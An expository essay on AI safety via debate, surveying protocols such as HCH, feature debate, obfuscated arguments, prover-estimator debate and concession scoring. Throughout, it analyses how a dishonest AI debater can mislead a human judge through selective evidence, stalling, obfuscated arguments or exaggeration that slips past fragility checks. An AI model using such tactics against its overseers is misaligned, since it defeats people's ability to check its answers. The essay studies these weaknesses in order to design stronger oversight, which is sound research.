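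Nobody has a comparable definition for the best vacation or the best immigration policy. The theorem doesn't specify which function a human judge fixes, or establish whether human judges are valid at all. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

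### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues fixed the judge first and then looked at which answers won. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier they trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debates, both players saw the whole image and the judge saw only what they revealed. One player had to argue for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it named in advance. They took turns revealing bright pixels, three each, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. In debates with only four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

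The figures before and after debate aren't quite comparable, because choosing between two digits is easier for the judge than choosing among ten. On the other hand, the experimenters tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

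The players chose each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. Their play was therefore probably close to the best possible, so the liar's wins reflect the judge and the rules more than weak play by the honest side. These wins were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and the liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. Irving and colleagues suggest that this may be because players can reveal only bright pixels. If they could reveal dark ones, an honest player could refute "8" by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

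If we used this game to define which digit an image shows, some fives would therefore count as eights. For some images, the verdict would also depend on who moves first. The honest player won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. We can count these cases as errors because people labeled the MNIST images without using the game.

### HCH, a definition without an opponent

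Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* proposes another way to extend one person's judgment to questions they can't answer alone, using a recursive definition. HCH, short for the title, answers a question the way a particular person would if they could ask HCH any further questions. The person can thus consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. Unlike debate, HCH has no opposing players.

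This definition is circular, so it can allow more than one answer. If the person always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the definition. We can avoid this by defining HCH as the limit of a series of levels. At level 0 the person answers alone, and at each higher level they can consult the level below. A comment on Christiano's post describes a similar construction with trained systems and notes that it would take infinitely many rounds of training, so a real system can only approximate HCH.

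To count the primes below 100, the person would ask one copy about the numbers below 50 and another about the rest, then add the two replies. Each copy would split its range in the same way, down to single numbers. This takes 100 tests and 99 additions, whereas the debate followed one path through the same tree and needed one test. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a training method based on the same recursion as HCH, and note that both correspond to PSPACE, which can be defined by games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth.

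Debate and HCH differ in who has to find the smaller questions. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones, and Shah distinguishes two versions of it. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or break it into smaller questions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, a suitable breakdown only has to exist. The person must be able to check each of the smallest answers, and each larger answer, assuming the smaller ones are right. They must also never accept a wrong answer on the basis of right ones. HCH needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one, as long as the debaters are capable enough to find the breakdown.

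Suppose the question is whether there are infinitely many primes. Alice can point out that if we multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. A judge who knows some school mathematics can check this. But in HCH, the same person might never think to ask a copy of themselves about that product. HCH could try every possible line of questions, and Shah notes that whether this lets it match debate depends on how much computation one allows.

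Debate and HCH can therefore define correctness differently, even when both start from the same person's standards. HCH gives the answers that the person could reach with unlimited help from copies of themselves. Debate also accepts answers that the person could not reach that way but would recognise as correct once shown the right argument. This favours debate if "correct" is meant to cover undiscovered mathematics. But the broader definition also gives debaters more room to find arguments that the person wrongly accepts.

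*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* defends debate without relying on either version of factored cognition. It assumes only that every bad proposal or argument has a flaw that someone could explain to the judge. To support this assumption, the essay asks what it would mean for something to violate our values if nobody could ever explain the violation to us. The essay does not consider the assumption clearly true. The argument for it is stronger for values than for facts, because a claim about the number of primes can be false even if nobody could explain the mistake to us.

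## A debate model in which many answers are optimal

In the debates about prime numbers, an honest Bob could always lead the judge to the mistake. Kovařík and Carey study debates that may stop before the judge has heard everything relevant. In their model, *feature debate*, best play sometimes supports a single answer and sometimes a range of answers, and the true answer may not be among them.

### The rules

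A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features. This value also lies between 0 and 1, so an answer can be a probability or a degree. Both debaters know the whole world, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The debate runs as follows:

1. The debaters simultaneously name their answers, a₁ and a₂.
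2. A coin toss decides who speaks first.
3. They take turns revealing features, one per turn and never the same one twice, until each has had N turns.
4. The judge works out the expected value of f given the revealed features. Call this final belief b.
5. The first debater receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the second loses the same amount.

Each debater therefore wants the judge's final belief to be closer to their own answer than to the opponent's. The true answer doesn't appear in the payoff formula, so it affects the payoffs only through the features the judge hears about.

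The model leaves out lies about single features, because the judge can check one feature per debate and would penalise a lie that the opponent pointed out. But debaters can still mislead by choosing what to reveal. The judge updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, but ignores that the debaters selected the evidence strategically.

### Three features and one turn each

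Suppose the question asks for the exclusive-or of three features, each of which is 0 or 1. The exclusive-or is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The judge thinks each feature is independently 1 with probability 0.1. In fact all three are 1, so the true answer is 1. Each debater speaks once. The world also has features that don't affect the answer, so a debater can pass by revealing one of those.

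The judge's belief depends on how many of the three features the debaters reveal:

- **None:** either exactly one feature is 1 or all three are, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244.
- **One:** the other two must be equal, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- **Two:** the last one must be 1, which has probability 0.1.

Say Alice has given the higher answer, so she wants the judge's belief to be high, and Bob wants it to be low. If Alice speaks first and reveals a relevant feature, Bob reveals another and the belief ends at 0.1. She does better to pass, because Bob then passes too and the belief stays at 0.244. If Bob speaks first, Alice can always bring the belief to 0.82 by revealing a feature if he passes and passing if he reveals one.

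The final belief is therefore 0.244 or 0.82, depending on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers from 0.244 to 0.82, inclusive, so the true answer, 1, is not optimal.

### Why the optimal answers form an interval

In general, let L be the final belief under best play when the debater who wants a high belief speaks first, and U the final belief when that debater speaks second:

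L = max min … max min b  
U = min max … min max b

Each "max" or "min" is one debater's choice of a feature. L is never greater than U, because speaking second is never a disadvantage in this model.

Since both orders are equally likely, Alice's expected payoff is the average of her payoffs at b = L and b = U. For any answer a, the distances from a to L and to U add up to (U − L) + 2d(a), where d(a) is the distance from a to the interval, or 0 if a lies inside it. Most terms cancel, leaving

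Alice's expected payoff = d(Bob's answer) − d(Alice's answer)

(The published proof gives half this amount, but the error doesn't affect the result.) So every answer inside the interval is optimal, whatever the opponent says.

In the example, if Alice says 0.7 and Bob says 0.3, whoever speaks last gains 0.4, so neither has an advantage before the coin toss. If Alice says 1 and Bob says 0.7, she loses 0.3 when she speaks first and 0.06 even when she speaks last. Her average loss is 0.18, the distance from 1 to the interval.

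The rules are the same for both debaters, so the value of the whole game is 0 for every question, and we can't use it to identify the right answer. If we call an answer correct only when its defender can expect a gain against every other answer, this question has no correct answer. If the defender only has to avoid an expected loss, every number from 0.244 to 0.82 is correct.

The ambiguity remains even if the speaking order is fixed in advance, because the second speaker's best plan is then to toss a coin and answer with one end of the interval, 0.244 or 0.82. But the ambiguity disappears if the rules allow only the answers 0 and 1. The true answer, 1, is then the only optimal one, because it is 0.18 from the interval while 0 is 0.244 from it.

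### One optimal answer, and it is wrong

In another example, the world and judge are the same, but the question is whether all three features are 1. The judge's belief starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.01 after one relevant feature is revealed and to 0.1 after two. Alice, who wants a high belief, reveals one feature, and Bob passes. The belief ends at 0.01 whoever speaks first, so 0.01 is the only optimal answer, although the true answer is again 1.

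Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because the debater arguing for "yes" has to reveal every relevant feature, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. They also describe questions that reward stalling. Suppose one unlikely fact would ruin an otherwise good plan, but a second, equally unlikely fact would fix the problem. If both facts hold, a dishonest debater can reveal the first, and the honest one then has to spend a turn revealing the second. With enough such pairs, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the main argument.

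The game's value is always unique because the game is zero-sum, but the optimal answer is unique only if both speaking orders lead to the same final belief, so that L = U. That answer is true only if the belief also equals the actual value of f. Sornwanee's agents, whose judge also fails to account for selection, can all settle on one false answer.

### How accurate every equilibrium has to be

Kovařík and Carey also define a graded form of truth promotion. A debate is ε-truth promoting in a given world if every answer that a Nash equilibrium can produce there is within ε of the truth. Plain truth promotion means ε is 0 in every possible world. By their lemma, this happens only if L and U both equal the true answer. It isn't enough for the interval to contain the truth, because nothing in the game would lead the debaters to choose the truth over the other optimal answers.

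The paper also defines a weaker standard, which averages the error over worlds. The two standards give very different results for the exclusive-or question. The world in the example has a probability of only 0.001. With probability 0.972, at most one of the three features is 1, and the only optimal answer is 0.18 when the truth is 0 or 0.82 when the truth is 1. If exactly two features are 1, the truth is 0 but every answer from 0.18 to 0.82 is optimal. The worst possible error is therefore 0.82, but the average error is just under 0.2 even if the debaters always settle on the worst optimal answer.

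A judge can reasonably expect to be misled in a one-in-a-thousand world, but this defence requires the judge's initial probabilities to be right. If such features are usually 1 and the judge wrongly thinks they are usually 0, the bad case is typical. Kovařík and Carey warn that their worst cases might become the norm with a biased judge. Good average performance is also less reassuring for a definition than for a training method, because the definition would still count a false answer as correct in some worlds.

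### Enough turns to reveal everything

A feature debate is always truth promoting if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. Either debater alone can then reveal all of them, so neither can keep the judge from the truth. Having an opponent matters here because in Sornwanee's model, a single adviser with enough time could also convince the human of the truth, but one that slightly prefers the human to be wrong can use the time to argue for a falsehood.

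A longer debate can be worse than a shorter one if it still has too few turns. If each debater in the exclusive-or example gets two turns instead of one, the interval of optimal answers grows from 0.244–0.82 to 0.1–0.82. With three turns each, it shrinks to the single answer 1. Kovařík and Carey prove that being one turn short can be as bad as possible, with an error of up to 1 in the worst world and 1/2 on average. The average of 1/2 comes from an exclusive-or in which each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's belief then stays at 1/2 until the last relevant feature appears, so in a debate that is one turn short, 1/2 is the only optimal answer. It correctly reflects that the judge has learned nothing, but the true answer is always 0 or 1.

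Debates can stop earlier when some features matter much less than others. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. Ten turns each are then enough to bring the error below 0.001, because either debater can reveal the ten most important features, and the rest can change the answer by at most 1/1,024 in total.

The debate needs so many turns partly because the debaters may say so little. If Alice could state the exclusive-or of each half of the features, Bob could pick the half he disputed, as in the debate about primes. With a million features, 20 such splits would leave one feature for the judge to check. The cross-examination method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also relies on claims about intermediate results. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch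 in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims about smaller parts of the picture, down to a pixel the judge can inspect. Li and colleagues allow claims about parts of an argument but penalise arguments that are too sensitive to single errors, and an exclusive-or argument is as sensitive as possible.

### Independent evidence

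The optimal answer is also unique when the features are independent pieces of evidence about some yes-or-no fact, meaning that learning one feature would not help someone who already knew the fact predict the others. Each feature then multiplies the judge's odds of "yes" by a fixed factor, regardless of what else the judge has heard. The debaters reveal their strongest evidence, and the speaking order makes no difference.

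Suppose the question is how likely a used car is to last five more years, given everything one could find out about it. The judge starts at even odds. Five findings favour the car, and each doubles the odds, while one finding against it divides them by eight. All six give odds of 2⁵/8, or 4 to 1, so the true answer is 0.8. But if each debater speaks once, the judge hears one finding on each side and ends with odds of 2/8, or 1 to 4, so the only optimal answer is 0.2. Each further turn per debater doubles the odds, because the debater arguing against the car has nothing relevant left to reveal, and the debate reaches 0.8 after five turns each.

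In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) design rules for a judge who remembers that the debaters selected their evidence, and who would therefore ask how much more each side has. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage more often went with higher or lower productivity. There are 40 cases, 32 on one side and 8 on the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each of two opposed economists. Both economists can easily supply four, so the examples don't show which outcome was more common.

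The politician can instead publish a random ranking of all sets of four cases and favour the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets, while the other has only 70. The economist with fewer cases therefore wins about 0.2% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that rules like this make few errors whenever the side that should win has many more arguments. But the rule detects only which side has more cases. The politician has already decided that having more cases makes a side right, and must know roughly how lopsided the evidence could be.

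### Reversing the speaking order as a test

Someone who runs a debate usually can't compare the result with the truth, so Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order instead. If the debaters give two different optimal answers, whoever speaks second gains exactly the difference between them. A large gain means that the interval of optimal answers is wide. The truth can't be close to both ends of a wide interval, so some optimal answer is off by at least half the interval's width.

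A small gain is much weaker evidence. If both debaters in the exclusive-or example answer 0.5, neither gains anything from speaking second, even though the interval is wide. We can avoid this problem by assigning the debaters the answers 0 and 1 and comparing the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. The table gives the change in belief for each example.

| Debate | Optimal answers | True answer | Change when the order is reversed | Largest error |
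|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, one turn each | 0.244 to 0.82 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.756 |
| Exclusive-or, two turns each | 0.1 to 0.82 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Exclusive-or, three turns each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are all three features 1? One turn each | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Used car, one turn each | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The debate with the largest error in the table perfectly passes the test of reversing the order of play. The test can reveal that a game has no unique answer, but it can't show that a unique answer is true. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the order of play also made little difference, but some false digits won.

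With human judges, the advantage may go to the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without deliberate rhetorical manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. Kovařík and Carey's model rules out an advantage for the first speaker, though they had anticipated that first impressions might create one.

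However, the experiment used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, so some of the apparent order effect may come from the stories themselves. To find out how much, Liu and colleagues would have to run each debate in both orders.

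## Debate between players with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes both players have unlimited computing power, so in the debate about the primes below 100, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. A real player may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

### An error that neither player can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument for a false answer that contains only a few errors, which neither debater can locate.

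The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both players know that it is composite, because a fast test shows this without revealing the factors, but Alice claims that it is prime. Exactly one of the two factors is below the number's square root. Alice splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges that are equally likely to contain that factor, and claims that neither range contains a factor.

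One of her two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he disputes the true one, Alice has nothing false left to defend, and if he disputes the false one, she divides its range again. Bob needs about a thousand correct choices to reach the factor, so his chance of succeeding by guessing is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If he could always choose correctly, he could factor the number.

Bob can make his own argument from the test's result and a proof that the test works. But Alice can reply that some step in his proof is wrong and that she doesn't know which. The judge then faces two long arguments, and almost any step anyone checks in either turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because Bob might convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number.

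The example assumes that no feasible method can factor more than a tiny share of the products of two large random primes. The assumption has to be about many numbers, because for any single number there is a short program with the factor already written into it.

As of early December 2026, nobody had proved or disproved this assumption. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes September's record, the factoring of an 896-bit number, and considers 2,048-bit numbers still out of reach for ordinary computers. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the research told the Financial Times that it had not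 broken RSA-2048. A known algorithm would factor 2,048-bit numbers quickly on a large quantum computer, but nobody has built one.

Whether obfuscated arguments matter for a definition depends on which opponents it includes. If Alice has to beat every possible opponent, she fails, because one of them knows the factor. The definition then correctly rules out "prime" as an answer, although nobody could play the game that shows this. If she only has to beat opponents who use feasible methods, she wins almost every time with her false answer.

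### Obfuscation in ordinary arguments

Alice can also build such an argument without any large numbers. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either player knows, and claims both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. She then supports each of them in the same way, using two more undecided statements, B and C. This gives her four claims, of which exactly one is false (the arrow means "if … then"):

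| In fact | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B → A |
| A is false and B is false | (B → A) → A |
| A is true and C is true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4. After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They also found that honest arguments look much like obfuscated ones. An expert may know the answer from intuition that a layperson doesn't share, and then has to replace that intuition with a long chain of steps. Two of their honest arguments already had about 30 steps each with less than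 half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could check in full from a written argument. This reduces the set of questions debate can answer from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use random numbers and make occasional errors.

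### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step. The players first agree on a method for answering the question that takes T steps, some of which need human judgment. The simplest version of the debate is a cross-examination like the one about circuits. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step, using at most one human judgment.

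Here, "honesty wins" means that on every question the honest player beats any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes time T, the honest player needs only slightly more time, in proportion to T log T.

If the agreed method for RSA-2048 is the fast test, Alice has to write out the test's steps. Bob can run the test himself and point to the first step where her version differs from his. She can't use her argument about ranges, because it would require her to write out far too many claims.

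A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a clear methodological flaw. She has to estimate the probability that a person would agree the flaw is there, say 3/4. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree that it has the flaw.

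Small errors in such estimates can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore also requires that if the probability of each judgment shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². The honest player now wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise this probability.

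The protocol covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem because someone must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, explains why this requirement may be too restrictive. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge directly. If replacing those shortcuts with steps that people can judge squares the length of the argument, an argument of a million steps would grow to a trillion steps.

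Alice could instead write out only the short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes. But Bob may know that one of the steps is wrong without knowing which, so the problem of obfuscated arguments recurs.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the error. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains or loses in proportion to the error in Bob's estimate, depending on whether she got its direction right.

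Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she then divides that subclaim into ten and picks again, his estimate is off by only about 0.01, so she gains very little from an argument whose error she can't find herself.

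The same defence works against some true claims. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. Again, no single estimate is off by more than 0.1. For honest Alice to win, her argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Their original proof used a faulty definition of stability. They corrected it in the July 2026 revision, where they credit three authors who joined later with finding the error.

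With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. So in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds well, she maximizes her average payoff by answering almost all questions correctly.

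The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. It constructs his estimates by correcting them repeatedly, and each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. This matters less for a definition than for training. The required size of Bob's strategy also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

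As in feature debate, a good average is less reassuring for a definition, because Alice may still be wrong on a small share of the questions and the theorem doesn't show which ones. The result also depends on how often each question comes up.

### A random check and a limit on fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 gives a guarantee for each question separately. Before the debate, the players agree on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as "a statistical assumption is justified if most papers in the field are correct and support it". They also fix the number of levels d and a limit ρ on how fragile an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

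1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If these answers, combined by the rule, don't support her claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim, and the players return to move 2.
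5. After d levels, a human judges the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

The measure of fragility is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. Give every sensitive block S a weight w(S) of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have:

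fbs = max Σ w(S), where the sum of w(S) over all blocks containing i is at most 1 for each subclaim i

We can get the same number by giving weights to the subclaims instead. Each subclaim i gets a weight t(i) of at least 0, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is also the fractional block sensitivity:

fbs = min Σ t(i), where the sum of t(i) over all subclaims in S is at least 1 for each sensitive block S

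The two are equal by a standard theorem about linear programs. In move 4, Bob draws subclaim i with probability t(i)/fbs. Li and colleagues point out that limiting fbs to at most ρ is the same as requiring ρ-stability, so their protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate.

### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

Suppose the field has 600 papers and Alice says that 400 of them support her assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 300 papers support it, so at least 100 of her 400 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 400 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one.

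The fractional block sensitivity is 4. It is at least 4 because the 400 papers can be divided into four groups of 100, and reversing the answers in any one group would destroy the majority. Each group is therefore a sensitive block and can have a weight of 1. The sensitivity is at most 4 because each paper can be given a weight of 1/100. Every sensitive block contains at least 100 papers, so its total weight is at least 1, and the weights of all the papers add up to 4.

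Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 of them support her. If even one of the 50 doesn't, she has no majority. Each of the 50 is therefore a sensitive block by itself, so the fractional block sensitivity is 50, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. If the limit on fractional block sensitivity is 4, Alice loses before anyone looks at a paper, even if all 50 do support her.

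### The chance of catching a false answer

Suppose Alice's claim at some level is false, and let S be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Reversing only her answers in S would make all her answers true, and the rule would then give the true conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. So S is a sensitive block, and its subclaims have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all subclaims add up to at most ρ, since Alice would otherwise have lost in move 3. Bob's random draw therefore lands in S with probability at least 1/ρ.

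If it does, Alice has to defend another false answer at the next level, and the same argument applies again. After d levels, she faces the human judge with a false answer, or has already lost, with a probability of at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability 1/64. Running 293 debates, each ending in one human judgment, raises the probability of exposing it to 99%. If every claim has 600 subclaims, checking everything would take 600³, or 216 million, judgments.

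Honest Alice never loses if she has an argument within the limit and can answer any subclaim Bob picks. Honest Bob follows the same procedure against every opponent and doesn't need to know where the errors are. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, although winning for Bob means catching Alice at least once over many repeated debates.

They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose a checker sees Alice's entire argument and has help from an honest Bob, and the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every level. To keep its error probability to at most ε, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is 52 judgments.

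The reason is that a checker can't look everywhere. If it asks for m judgments, there is some set of final subclaims that would overturn the conclusion and that it looks into with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. Unless it looks there, it can't distinguish a true conclusion from a false one. (The proof assumes that all the final subclaims are different questions.)

### True answers that lose

Suppose each final subclaim is a question about a single paper, and k of 600 papers support the assumption, where k is more than 300. The claim "most papers support the assumption" then has a fractional block sensitivity of k/(k − 300). Under the limit, Alice can defend this claim with true answers only if that value is at most ρ.

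| Limit ρ | Supporting papers needed, out of 600 | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 400 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 334 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 301 | 301 | about 1 in 27 million |

With a limit of 4, "most" effectively means "at least two thirds". The opposite answer, that most papers don't support the assumption, is also hard to defend when the numbers are close. If between 202 and 399 papers support it, Alice can't defend either answer without making false statements, so neither is correct under the game definition. One of the two answers is still true, so vagueness isn't the reason that neither counts as correct.

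In this gap, Alice may even do better by exaggerating. Suppose 350 papers support the assumption and the debate has one level. If she says 350, the fractional block sensitivity is 7 and she loses immediately. If she says 400 by including 50 papers that don't support it, she passes the fragility check and Bob catches her with probability only 1/8. Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice only when a sturdy argument supports the truth.

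A true answer in mathematics can easily fail this test. Suppose Alice gives the correct number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ and supports it by dividing the range into parts and adding up the number of primes in each. Her argument is fragile because an error about any single number would change the total. She would win if both debaters had unlimited computing power, but under the new rules she loses unless she knows a less fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

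We could keep the fragile truths by calling an answer correct only if its defender can win with certainty. Bob could then draw subclaims at random, with no limit on fragility, and every false answer would have some chance of losing. But in the RSA-2048 example, this chance is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody could distinguish the false answer from a true one by playing. The limit on fragility makes the difference large enough to observe, but the game then counts an answer as correct only if it is true and has a sturdy argument that the defender can find.

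### A judge that players can ask but not inspect

All these proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, or black box. Anyone can ask it a question and get an answer, but nobody can see how it reaches the answer. Both the lower bound and the case for rejecting fragile arguments depend on this assumption.

Fragile arguments are less of a problem when a checker's full program is available. By the PCP theorem, we can rewrite the solution to a precisely defined problem so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check of the whole. Another theorem shows that a single prover with no opponent can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in their 2023 paper that both theorems fail when the computation may consult a black box. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that such methods could work for human judgment, because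 someone would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge would help.

In Li and colleagues' model, the oracle is the human judge, so the correct answer to a final subclaim is whatever the judge would say about it, and the honest player needs to know what that is. Limiting fragility gives some protection against the judge's mistakes. If 400 of 600 papers support the conclusion, the judge could wrongly reject any 99 of those 400, or find them borderline, without changing the conclusion. In the debate about primes, a single mistake about 91 was enough to change the winning answer. But the limit doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake about a hundred supporting papers, for example by rejecting a sound method that they all use.

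## Scoring each argument as it is made: concessions and prediction markets

In most of the debates described so far, payoffs depend only on how the debate ends. A losing debater has no reason to stop, because another misleading reply carries no penalty and might work. Two proposals from 2020 instead base payoffs on how each argument changes the judge's opinion.

### Debate with concessions

Abram Demski proposed the first of these games in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. One player makes a proposal, and the players then take turns either trying to rebut the previous argument or conceding. The judge assesses each new argument as if nobody could answer it. If a rebuttal seems decisive, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. Points accumulate across turns, and the debate may end at random after any turn.

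In Demski's example, someone has found $100 and asks how to spend it. Alice suggests a kitten. Bob replies that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gets +1 and Alice gets −2. Alice answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, so she gets +1 and Bob gets −2. Bob concedes, and both finish with −1.

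To see how the payoffs encourage honesty, suppose the debate has a 20% chance of ending after each turn and runs for at most three moves:

1. Alice gives a true answer.
2. Bob concedes, or uses a fake rebuttal that sounds convincing.
3. If Bob used the fake rebuttal and the debate hasn't ended, Alice exposes it.

Conceding gives Bob 0. The fake rebuttal gives him 1 point at once, but he loses 2 points with probability 0.8, so he expects 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 and is better off conceding. If the penalty were only 1 point, he would expect 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and would lie, because the debate might end before Alice could reply.

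In general, if the debate ends after each turn with probability p and the penalty is L, a fake rebuttal is worth 1 − (1 − p)L, so a debater does worse by lying if L is greater than 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 in the example. A penalty of 2 is enough if p is below 1/2. A penalty of 1 would make the game zero-sum, so Demski's reason for a larger penalty is also a reason to give up zero-sum payoffs.

The three-move limit lets a false answer from Alice stand. Bob can rebut it honestly, but Alice can then use a fake rebuttal on the last move and gain a point without risk. Bob's honest rebuttal is therefore worth −0.6 to him, so he concedes. We can fix this by removing the limit, so that the debate can always continue. Alice's fake rebuttal is then worth −0.6 to her, so she concedes instead, and Bob earns a point for his honest rebuttal. On average, Alice now loses 1.6 points by giving a false answer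 and none by giving a true one.

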